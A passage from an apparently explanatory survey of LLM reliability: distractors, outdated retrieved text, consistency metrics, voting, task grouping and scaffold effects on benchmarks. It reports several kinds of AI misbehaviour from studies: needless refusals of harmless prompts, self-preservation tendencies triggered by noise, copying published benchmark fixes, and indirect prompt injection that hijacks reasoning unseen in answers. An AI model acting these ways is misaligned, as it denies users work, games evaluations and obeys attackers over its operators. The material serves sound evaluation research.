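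Adding the irrelevant sentence changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. To see whether this average hid larger changes on individual questions, the researchers calculated Δᵢ, the model's accuracy on question i with the added sentence minus its accuracy without it. They then averaged the size of the change, |Δᵢ|, over all questions, and separately averaged the loss over the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most. Suppose a test has ten questions. Accuracy on one falls from 90% to 50%, accuracy on another rises from 40% to 80%, and the rest stay the same. The test score doesn't change, but the average size of the change is 8 points and the loss in the worst tenth is 40 points.

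Both measures would be above zero even if the added text did nothing, because accuracy over 20 attempts varies by chance and the worst tenth would include the questions where it happened to fall most. The researchers estimated this effect and subtracted it. GPT-5.5 still lost between 4.3 and 12.2 points on its worst tenth, depending on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 lost 26.2 points on MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 on GPQA-Diamond.

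The added text affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, so a team that finds one model's weak points learns almost nothing about its replacement's. GPT-5.4's answers also changed when the added text was random web pages or earlier questions and answers instead of invented words, and as few as ten tokens of invented words had some effect.

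These results come from models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning from off to low sharply reduced both measures and brought it close to GPT-5.5. More reasoning did not always help further. Between the medium and high settings, the loss in the worst tenth did not shrink for either model. An application that uses some reasoning should therefore still see effects, but smaller ones than the figures above.

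### Documents that resemble the question

Few real prompts contain thousands of invented words. A search component returns passages that resemble the request, and distractors do more harm when they resemble it. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took 2,766 questions and tasks from eleven datasets and added one of three kinds of distractor: random documents, random chat histories, or look-alike documents that share the question's subject but don't help answer it. The datasets cover reasoning problems, alignment tests, τ-bench's customer-service tasks and questions about retrieved documents. Most distractors were more than 12,000 tokens long.

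The paper's headline result is a drop of up to 80%, which comes from the weakest of the seven models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs. The drop is that large partly because the paper uses a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. This model's score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, which greatly reduced its overall result. The plain average of its eleven scores fell by 45%. The table shows plain averages for four of the models, calculated from the published scores.

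| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat history | Look-alike documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2% | 74.2% | 67.3% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 75.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% | 57.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4% | 65.6% | 61.0% | 59.8% |
| Llama 8B trained on R1 | 48.5% | 36.2% | 37.2% | 26.8% |

The losses are still large, and they vary widely by task. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, look-alike documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 87.7% to 83.2%. On the retail tasks, which are closest to the refund assistant's work, its score on the strict pass^k measure fell from 74.8% to 70.4% with random documents, 40.0% with random chat history and 25.2% with look-alike documents.

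Many of the look-alike documents are probably more misleading than what a normal search would return. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them with instructions to make the problem harder without changing the answer, and a language model rather than a person checked that the answer stayed the same. But the three retrieval datasets came with their own misleading passages, and on one of them, MultiHop-RAG, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score still fell from 84.0% to 33.0%.

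Lee and colleagues also claim that random text is enough to cause misaligned behaviour, but in their results table, the low scores they cite as their main evidence come from the look-alike documents. On BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on social stereotypes, those documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0% to 60.5% and R1's from 93.0% to 33.7%. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0% and 87.0%. The claim has better support on a test of whether models express a wish for self-preservation, where a random chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4% to 53.7%.

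The researchers sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how closely the distractor resembled the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the amount of text doesn't explain the pattern. When a model answered the same question several times with look-alike documents present, its longer answers were less accurate. A model that is already confused may simply write more, so this result need not conflict with the finding that reasoning steadied GPT-5.4.

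### An outdated policy

The shop's old returns policy is a distractor that used to be true. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested passages like this with 959 multiple-choice questions. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on a date in 2015. One passage gives the right figure, another correctly gives the figure for 2016, and a third presents the 2016 figure as the one for 2015. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

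For questions that a model got right without any passage, adding only the true passage about the wrong year, place or subject led the models to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, and adding only the false passage did so in 75.4%. When the prompt also contained the correct passage, these figures fell to 0.9% and 21.0%.

This is fairly reassuring for the shop if its old policy has a date and the search also returns the new one. An old policy with no date is more like the false passage, because it appears to describe the current rules. The order of the passages then matters a lot. The models chose the wrong answer in 38.1% of cases when the false passage came first, compared with 3.9% when the correct passage came first.

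Instructing the models to use only passages that apply to the question roughly halved the wrong choices caused by true but inapplicable passages, mainly because the models declined to answer far more often. Accuracy fell even when the correct passage was in the prompt. If a shop added such an instruction, its assistant might turn away customers whose requests it could have handled.

### Training models to ignore distractors

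Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three open models. Changing the prompt rarely helped. Fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, usually made the models do worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, did better, especially when the reward also depended on finding the helpful information among the distractors. With look-alike documents, this method raised Qwen3-4B's plain average from 34.4% to 42.9% and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 50.3% to 52.7%. Scores without distractors rose too, so some of the gain may reflect general improvement.

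Other developers have had more success with training on examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from November, describes a base model, one that has not yet learned to follow instructions. Adding irrelevant documents to factual questions lowered its scores by 30–40%. Training it on questions accompanied by irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. The problem therefore still occurs in new models, but its size depends on how the developer trained them.

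### Where an application's distractors come from

An application can add distractors to every call. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) identifies three sources in the search process. The document collection may contain duplicates and outdated pages, the search may return related passages that don't answer the request, and the program may split and combine passages badly. Chat history and tool output add more distractors. When the refund assistant looks up an order, the record may include a delivery address, a loyalty balance and several earlier purchases, although the assistant needs only the price of one kettle.

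Small effects also accumulate over several calls. Suppose distractors raise the chance of an error from 1% to 2% per call. If a task needs ten correct calls and the errors are independent, its failure rate rises from about 10% to 18%. A mistake can also stay in the history and mislead later calls. Lee and colleagues found that giving models a retriever and other tools raised their scores on clean questions but lowered them when distractors were present.

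*MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents even helped. Developers can also control much of what enters the prompt. The shop can delete its old policy, and Lee and colleagues recommend putting the question last, after the retrieved material.

### Planted instructions

Some misleading text in a prompt is there on purpose. Anyone who can write a product review, an email or a web page that an application later retrieves can put instructions in it for the model, which is called indirect prompt injection. An average failure rate on ordinary traffic is a reasonable measure of the effect of accidental noise, but a low average offers little protection against an attacker, who can look for text that works and reuse it. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) measured how models respond when a prompt contains an unrelated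 task and an instruction to carry it out. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU fell from 89.2% to less than 1%. Guessing would give about 25%, so R1 must have been following the planted text in most cases.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most resistant of the six models. Its accuracy on the same test fell from 99.0% to 84.9% with the most damaging kind of task, though on MATH it lost up to 29 points. Larger models were not always more resistant, as Qwen3-4B generally did better than Qwen3-8B, and simple arithmetic could be as disruptive as competition problems. In 75% of the R1 failures that Zhang, Xu and colleagues classified, the model worked on the planted task in its reasoning but did not mention it in its answer, so a developer who logs only answers would miss the cause. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on examples of ignoring the planted task raised its average accuracy under attack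 on the MMLU questions from about 4% to 56%, still well short of the 84% it scored without an attack.

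## Easy questions repeated, varied and combined

A model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, even when the prompt contains nothing irrelevant. A benchmark averages these attempts, but an application depends on each one. The refund assistant may read hundreds of order records a day, and the shop needs nearly all of these easy readings to be correct. Researchers have tested for this inconsistency by repeating easy questions, varying them slightly, and putting several into one prompt.

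### An exam of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tests 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Others ask the model to sort a list, reverse a string or follow a formatting instruction. About 58% of the prompts include an image.

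The prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that need the same skill. In one family, the original asks for the colour of the second letter of each word in a picture, and a variant asks for the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The variants can have different answers, so they differ more than the reworded questions in Brittlebench do. Each model attempted every prompt six times, and a Gemini model compared the answers with the correct ones. Claude Fable 5.2 later reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged that only 3% might be right.

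Four people also attempted each original prompt, with only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four solved its original. On the originals they kept, people were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models averaged higher than that across all the prompts, so the exam does not show that models are worse than people at easy tasks. It measures the models' consistency, and the researchers did not measure people's consistency.

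Among all the candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and language and best on pictures, while models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. A developer who relies on how easy a task feels may therefore misjudge where a model will fail.

### Right once and right every time

Two measures separate what a model can do from what it does reliably. Suppose a model attempts a prompt n times and gets c attempts right. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts, drawn at random from the n, is correct, while pass^k, as before, requires all k to be correct. In symbols,

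pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and equals 0 if b is larger than a. When k is 1, both measures equal c/n, the ordinary score.

If a model gets five of its six attempts right, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. Any four of the six attempts include at least three correct ones, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong attempt, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. A model with a true success rate of 5/6 would get four independent attempts all right 48% of the time. The formula gives the right value on average over many sets of six attempts, but it is rough for a single prompt.

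The family versions combine the four prompts in a family:

family pass@k = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄)

family pass^k = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × b₄

Here a₁ to a₄ are the pass@k values of the four prompts, and b₁ to b₄ are their pass^k values. Family pass^4 is therefore the probability that 16 attempts, four on each prompt, are all correct. If a model tries each prompt six times and gets 23 of the 24 attempts right, its family pass^4 is 33%.

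This is a strict standard. A person who made mistakes independently on 9.2% of attempts, the error rate of the people in the study, would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time.

### From 6.6 points to 29.4

The table shows five of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort that Kelly and colleagues tested.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
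| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for all 18 models, so each model could answer at least one question correctly in nearly every family. Answering all of them correctly, which family pass^4 measures, was much harder. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 points on family pass^4.

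Most of that increase comes from multiplying probabilities. If each model tried each of the four prompts in a family once, with an independent chance of success equal to its pass@1, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all four right 91.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 69.2% of the time, a gap of 22 points without repeating any prompt.

If the 16 attempts were independent, the same calculation would give 70% and 23%. Both models did much better than that because, like the best system in CRM-Agent-Bench, they tend to fail repeatedly on the same items.

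The two models differ in how consistently they fail. In four attempts at a prompt, GPT-6.2 Astra failed at least once 2.5% of the time and failed all four 2.1% of the time, so its four results almost always agreed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 12.2% and 5.8%, so about half of its imperfect sets of four included at least one correct answer. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half to prompts with mixed results.

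Some of Claude Opus 5.5's failures were refusals, in which a safety filter or similar block stopped the attempt although the prompt was harmless. This happened in 1.6% of its attempts. If refusals and cut-off answers counted as correct, its family pass^4 would be 67.4%. It makes sense to count refusals as failures, because a customer who gets no answer still has no refund, but they need a different fix from wrong answers.

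A model that failed one prompt in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In 61% to 85% of the families where a top-twelve model had any failure, it failed only one prompt and solved the other three on every attempt. Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt at least once, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it failed. The other three prompts had 11 failures in total. A team that tests one version of a task, even many times, may therefore miss a failure on a very similar one.

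### Pictures and reasoning effort

An LLM judge classified the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to errors in reading images. A second judge gave nearly the same share. The most common errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. In 40% of the cases the judge examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. The nine best models had a family pass^4 between 83% and 97% on text-only families, and between 64% and 89% on families with images. The refund assistant could make similar errors if customers sent photographs of their cracked kettles.

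Extra reasoning before answering helped far more with text and symbols than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

The overall benefit also varied between models. Reducing GPT-6.2 Astra's effort to low lowered its pass@1 by only 2.9 points but its family pass^4 by 18.1. Gemini 4 Neon lost nothing, and Claude Opus 5.5 lost only 2.0 points of family pass^4. A developer who chooses a cheaper setting because the average score barely changes may lose much of the model's consistency.

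These failure rates do not carry over directly to everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four attempts, and they chose the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results were released after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so the selection did not target those models' errors. But the questions come from areas where models tend to struggle. The models also had no tools, whereas an application can use ordinary code to count letters or sort a list.

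### Twenty steps in a row

Many applications need several correct steps to finish one task. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, then all N steps succeed with probability p^N. With the pass@1 figures above as p, GPT-6.2 Astra would complete a 20-step task with probability 0.978^20, or about 0.64, and Claude Opus 5.5 with probability 0.912^20, or about 0.16.

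Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can be before its chance of success falls to some level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At even odds (s = 0.5), the formula gives about 31 steps for p = 0.978 and between seven and eight for p = 0.912. Small improvements in p can be valuable. A model that is right 99% of the time reaches even odds at 69 steps and one that is right 99.9% of the time reaches them at 693, although their benchmark scores would differ by less than a point.

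The formula is misleading when errors are not independent, as with GPT-6.2 Astra's steady failures. Suppose a company builds many 20-step processes from steps like the exam's prompts. About 64% of the processes would work nearly every time and most of the rest would fail nearly every time, so no single process would have a 64% chance of success. Steady failures are easier to find in testing, and the company could replace the faulty step with ordinary code.

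Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The plan and the facts were in the prompt, so the models only had to look up a number and add it. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model tested, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

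To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, accuracy at that turn was below its starting level, so the length of the conversation also lowered accuracy. Larger models were still affected by earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were not. In a separate test, GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, carried out 432.

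Because of results like these, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding a "useful null model" and not a confirmed law. According to the survey, long runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

A system that checks its work and recovers from errors can do much better than p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with made-up rates. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of correcting it at each step, about 60% survive.

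Real systems often miss the chance to recover from errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Because the sample excludes runs that a check rescued, it cannot show how often checking works.

Retrying can also do damage, as when the shop's program repeats a refund after a timeout. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite UndoBench, a benchmark in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every request that changed a record carried a unique key, which let the receiving system recognise repeats. The shop's payment system needs such a key no matter how accurate the model is.

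### Taking a vote

A program can safely repeat a model call that returns an answer and changes nothing else. It can ask the same question several times and use the most common answer, a method known as majority voting or self-consistency. Voting works if the errors are spread across different wrong answers, because the correct answer then gets more votes than any one of them.

Chen, Davis and colleagues found in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024) that more votes can also make a system worse. They call a question easy if the model's most likely answer is correct, and hard if that answer is wrong. As the number of calls grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be right on an easy question and almost certain to be wrong on a hard one. In their experiments, the model answered one easy question correctly 67% of the time. On one hard question, it gave the correct answer 34% of the time and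 a particular wrong answer 56%.

Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers, and a model has an 85% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. A majority vote over three independent calls is correct if at least two of them are correct, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single call is correct. Voting therefore raises accuracy on the easy half from 85% to 93.9% and lowers it on the hard half from 40% to 35.2%.

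| Calls per question | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 62.2% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Three calls give slightly better results than one, but eleven give slightly worse results. Adding calls soon brings little further improvement on the easy questions, while results on the hard ones keep getting worse.

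Chen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they ran GPT-3.5 on real tests. They classed 53% of the MMLU physics questions as easy for the model and 47% as hard. More of the questions would be easy for a stronger model, so voting would do less harm.

Later studies have found the same split. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on GPQA-Diamond, comparing a single answer with a vote of 64. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, and accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because accuracy improved a lot on a minority of questions. Guessing would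 score about 25%, so most of the test was very hard for these models.

A model that reasons at length gets more questions right, but a vote among its repeated answers may be less likely to correct the errors that remain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Agreement between repeated answers was therefore weaker evidence that they were right. The practical effect was limited, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could change the result.

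*Humanity's First Exam* shows that voting could do little for the best model. Pass@4 is the share of cases in which at least one of four attempts is correct, so no method of choosing among the four can beat it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pass@4 is 97.9%, only 0.1 points above pass@1. For Claude Opus 5.5, even choosing perfectly would raise accuracy only from 91.2% to 94.2%.

A program can also override the vote with a further check, such as more reasoning or a second model. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the wrong answers a check corrects separately from the right answers it spoils. Two checks can raise accuracy by similar amounts while spoiling different numbers of right answers. In the paper's comparisons, a second model could improve on a weaker model's vote, but the combination had no clear advantage over the better model alone.

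When the right answer is the most likely one at every step, voting can be extremely effective. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call, discarded suspicious replies, such as badly formatted ones, and repeated the call until one answer led every other by k votes. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins with probability

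1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Without voting, a model that gets each move right with probability p = 0.99 would be expected to fail after about 100 moves. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of finishing all the moves without an error is about 34%, and with a lead of four it is about 99%. The actual system finished without an error, using a relatively small model that did not reason at length.

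This result is strong evidence that long tasks don't have to fail because small errors add up. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well, because its rules are fixed, each call receives the exact position of the disks, and a simple known procedure gives the next move. By contrast, the refund assistant's search component might return only the outdated returns policy. Every call would then receive the same wrong rule, and the vote would probably approve the wrong refund by a wide margin.

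### Several tasks in one prompt

A customer might ask for a refund, a change of address and a copy of an invoice in one message. Developers also combine tasks on purpose, because one long call can be cheaper than many short ones. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that can solve tasks alone can still solve them in a group.

The researchers selected tasks that a model had solved in each of three separate attempts, then put three, six, ten or twenty of them in one prompt without changing them. The tasks came from eight datasets, including GPQA-Diamond, school mathematics, integrals and simple factual questions. They marked each task separately, so a longer list could not lower the score merely by giving the model more chances to make an error. They also measured accuracy on single tasks in new runs, because a model that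 had been lucky in the selection runs would otherwise seem to get worse.

All eight models lost accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, and they lost more as the number of tasks grew. Claude Opus 5, the only commercial model in the study, lost about 7 points when a prompt contained ten questions. The smaller models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs lost the most.

The researchers also ran a test with six questions per prompt, including questions the models could not reliably solve. The table shows the results for five of the models on GPQA-Diamond.

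| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in a group of six | Tokens per question alone | Tokens per question in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | 689 | 564 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | 4,303 | 2,740 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% | 4,597 | 1,500 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1 | 47.7% | 32.1% | 7,424 | 1,771 |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1 | 49.1% | 23.6% | 6,686 | 1,305 |

Claude Opus 5 lost less than a point in this test, compared with 7 points in the first. The groups were smaller, and the full set includes questions that the model often misses, where its score had less room to fall. For a company that uses a leading model on mixed work, the smaller figure is probably the better guide.

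Li and colleagues think the cause is that models reason less about each task when a prompt contains more tasks. In the open models, a task in a group of k got roughly k^m times as much reasoning as the same task alone. The median m was −0.54, so a task in a group of ten got about 29% of its usual reasoning. Reasoning shrank much less in Qwen3.8 27B, where the median m was −0.15 and a task in a group of ten got about 71%.

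Models shortened their reasoning by about the same proportion on easy and difficult tasks. They usually still solved the tasks that needed only a little reasoning, but often failed those that normally needed a lot. On two datasets of simple factual and yes-or-no questions, grouping the questions six at a time raised most models' scores.

The researchers checked other explanations. Few responses ran out of space, and on most datasets the grading program could read nearly all the answers. They also gave models one task at a time and cut off the reasoning at about the length it had reached when the tasks were grouped. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, most on tasks that needed long reasoning, although the abrupt cutoff lowered it more than grouping did. This supports their explanation, but they do not know why models shorten their reasoning. They could not measure Claude Opus 5's reasoning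 on each task, so the evidence for the same cause in that model is indirect.

For a given model, mostly the same tasks failed in groups of different sizes, with a correlation of 0.81 after correction for noise, but the correlation between models was only 0.24. A team can therefore test which tasks its model should handle alone, but it may have to repeat the test when it changes models. Li and colleagues put robust tasks in large groups and fragile ones in small groups or alone, which cut token use by an average of 43% without lowering average accuracy. That figure excludes a set of competition problems, almost all of which had to run alone.

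Each group in the study contained independent tasks of the same kind, so the results may not apply directly to a customer's mixed message. Requests for an address change and a copy of an invoice are closer to the simple tasks that grouping did not harm. If the message also includes a dispute over several past orders, the program could handle the dispute in a separate call.

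## The same model in different scaffolds

The scaffold, the program around the model, determines whether a customer's three requests share one model call or get one each. Switching scaffolds can change a score by much more than the 15% Epoch AI reported for one model.

SWE-bench Verified Mini contains 50 of the software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of them in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for such repairs, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. With the same change of scaffold, GPT-5 at medium reasoning fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 percentage points. These results come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a group at Princeton University. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite them to argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks and among models of similar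 strength.

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the scaffold puts back into the prompt. If a software test fails and the scaffold leaves out the error message, the model cannot use that message to correct its code. A better model would fail the test less often, but it could not use the missing message either.

They also tested three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold never retried a failed tool call or checked the model's work. The improved one shortened the conversation history and retried failed calls. The full one also checked each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

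| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal scaffold to the full one raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5. Within any one scaffold, the models were at most 5 points apart. Each model came first in one of the three scaffolds, but Kimi K2.6 led by only half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. Chance could easily have put it first.

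### Tools as part of a score

A scaffold includes the tools a model can use, and adding more does not always help. When Vercel, a web hosting company, cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. In another case that Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite, adding a search assistant raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by about two points, enough to reverse the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both results come from company websites.

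Web access can matter much more. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from public software projects, so anyone can look up the real fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the team blocked GitHub, where the fixes are published, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The revised benchmark blocks all of the agent's network access except to the model.

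A score earned with internet access therefore partly measures how well an agent looks things up. A buyer may want that skill in a research assistant. But if a company's code has never been public, the agent will have no published fixes to find, so the score earned without internet access is more relevant.

### How reliably a leaderboard ranks models

Comparing two scaffolds doesn't show how much a whole ranking depends on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines this across 22 agent benchmarks using generalizability theory, a kind of variance decomposition that psychologists developed for judging test scores. The detailed results come from the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The other 13 benchmarks each have too few tasks to analyze separately, so they are included only in a combined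 analysis.

Reliability runs from 0 to 1. It is the squared correlation between how the models stand on the benchmark and how they would stand on average over all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. For a benchmark with t tasks and s scaffolds, it is

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_E/(t × s))

V_M is the variance in ability between models. V_MT measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and V_MS measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them. V_E covers everything else, including chance. The formula omits any improvement that a scaffold gives equally to every model, because it doesn't change their order.

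As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by t shrink to nothing, but V_MS/s stays:

R → V_M / (V_M + V_MS/s)

Suppose V_M and V_MS both equal 1 and the benchmark uses two scaffolds. Its reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many tasks it has. A third scaffold would raise that limit to 0.75. A third scaffold also helps more than extra tasks in a benchmark of ordinary size. If V_MT is also 1 and V_E is 3.3, a benchmark with 50 tasks and two scaffolds has a reliability of 0.64. Using 500 tasks would raise it to 0.66, while adding a third scaffold instead would raise it to 0.73.

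The table gives the estimates for six of the nine benchmarks. A fixed system is a particular model in a particular scaffold. Reliability is much higher for ranking such systems, because differences between scaffolds then count as part of what the benchmark should measure.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Fixed systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published research | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
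| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairing software | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| AssistantBench | Searching the web | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Across all nine benchmarks, reliability is between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability most on the customer-service benchmark, but only by about 0.10.

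Hardy and colleagues also estimate inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how closely two scaffolds agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. As the number of tasks grows, this reliability approaches V_M/(V_M + V_MS), or 0.5 in the example above. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

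If a leaderboard tested the same ready-made product a buyer plans to use, on similar work, the figures for fixed systems offer some reassurance, but only about how the systems rank. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, which matters to a buyer who needs a minimum success rate.

The figures for models need more caution. Low reliability can mean that the models are about equally good. If V_M in the example fell from 1 to 0.25 and nothing else changed, the ceiling with two scaffolds would drop from 0.67 to 0.33, although the benchmark would be no worse. Each benchmark also has only two or three scaffolds, usually a general-purpose one and one or two designed for that benchmark. On USACO, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so the data contain almost no direct evidence about how the scaffolds affect the models' ranking.

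A combined analysis of the nine benchmarks gives more support to the idea that a model's ability carries over. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine, instead of drawing them all from one, raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The models' estimated abilities had an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.79 with their results on four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the models' scores. Each comparison had only six to 20 models, so the advantage over the simple average is uncertain.

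### Evidence that the model matters most

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, gives the model a much larger role. The study treats each leaderboard entry as a student taking a test, with

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability that the entry solves a given task. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. An entry whose ability equals the task's difficulty has log-odds of 0 and a 50% chance, and log-odds of 1 correspond to a 73% chance. Bulut then splits ability into three parts:

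ability = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

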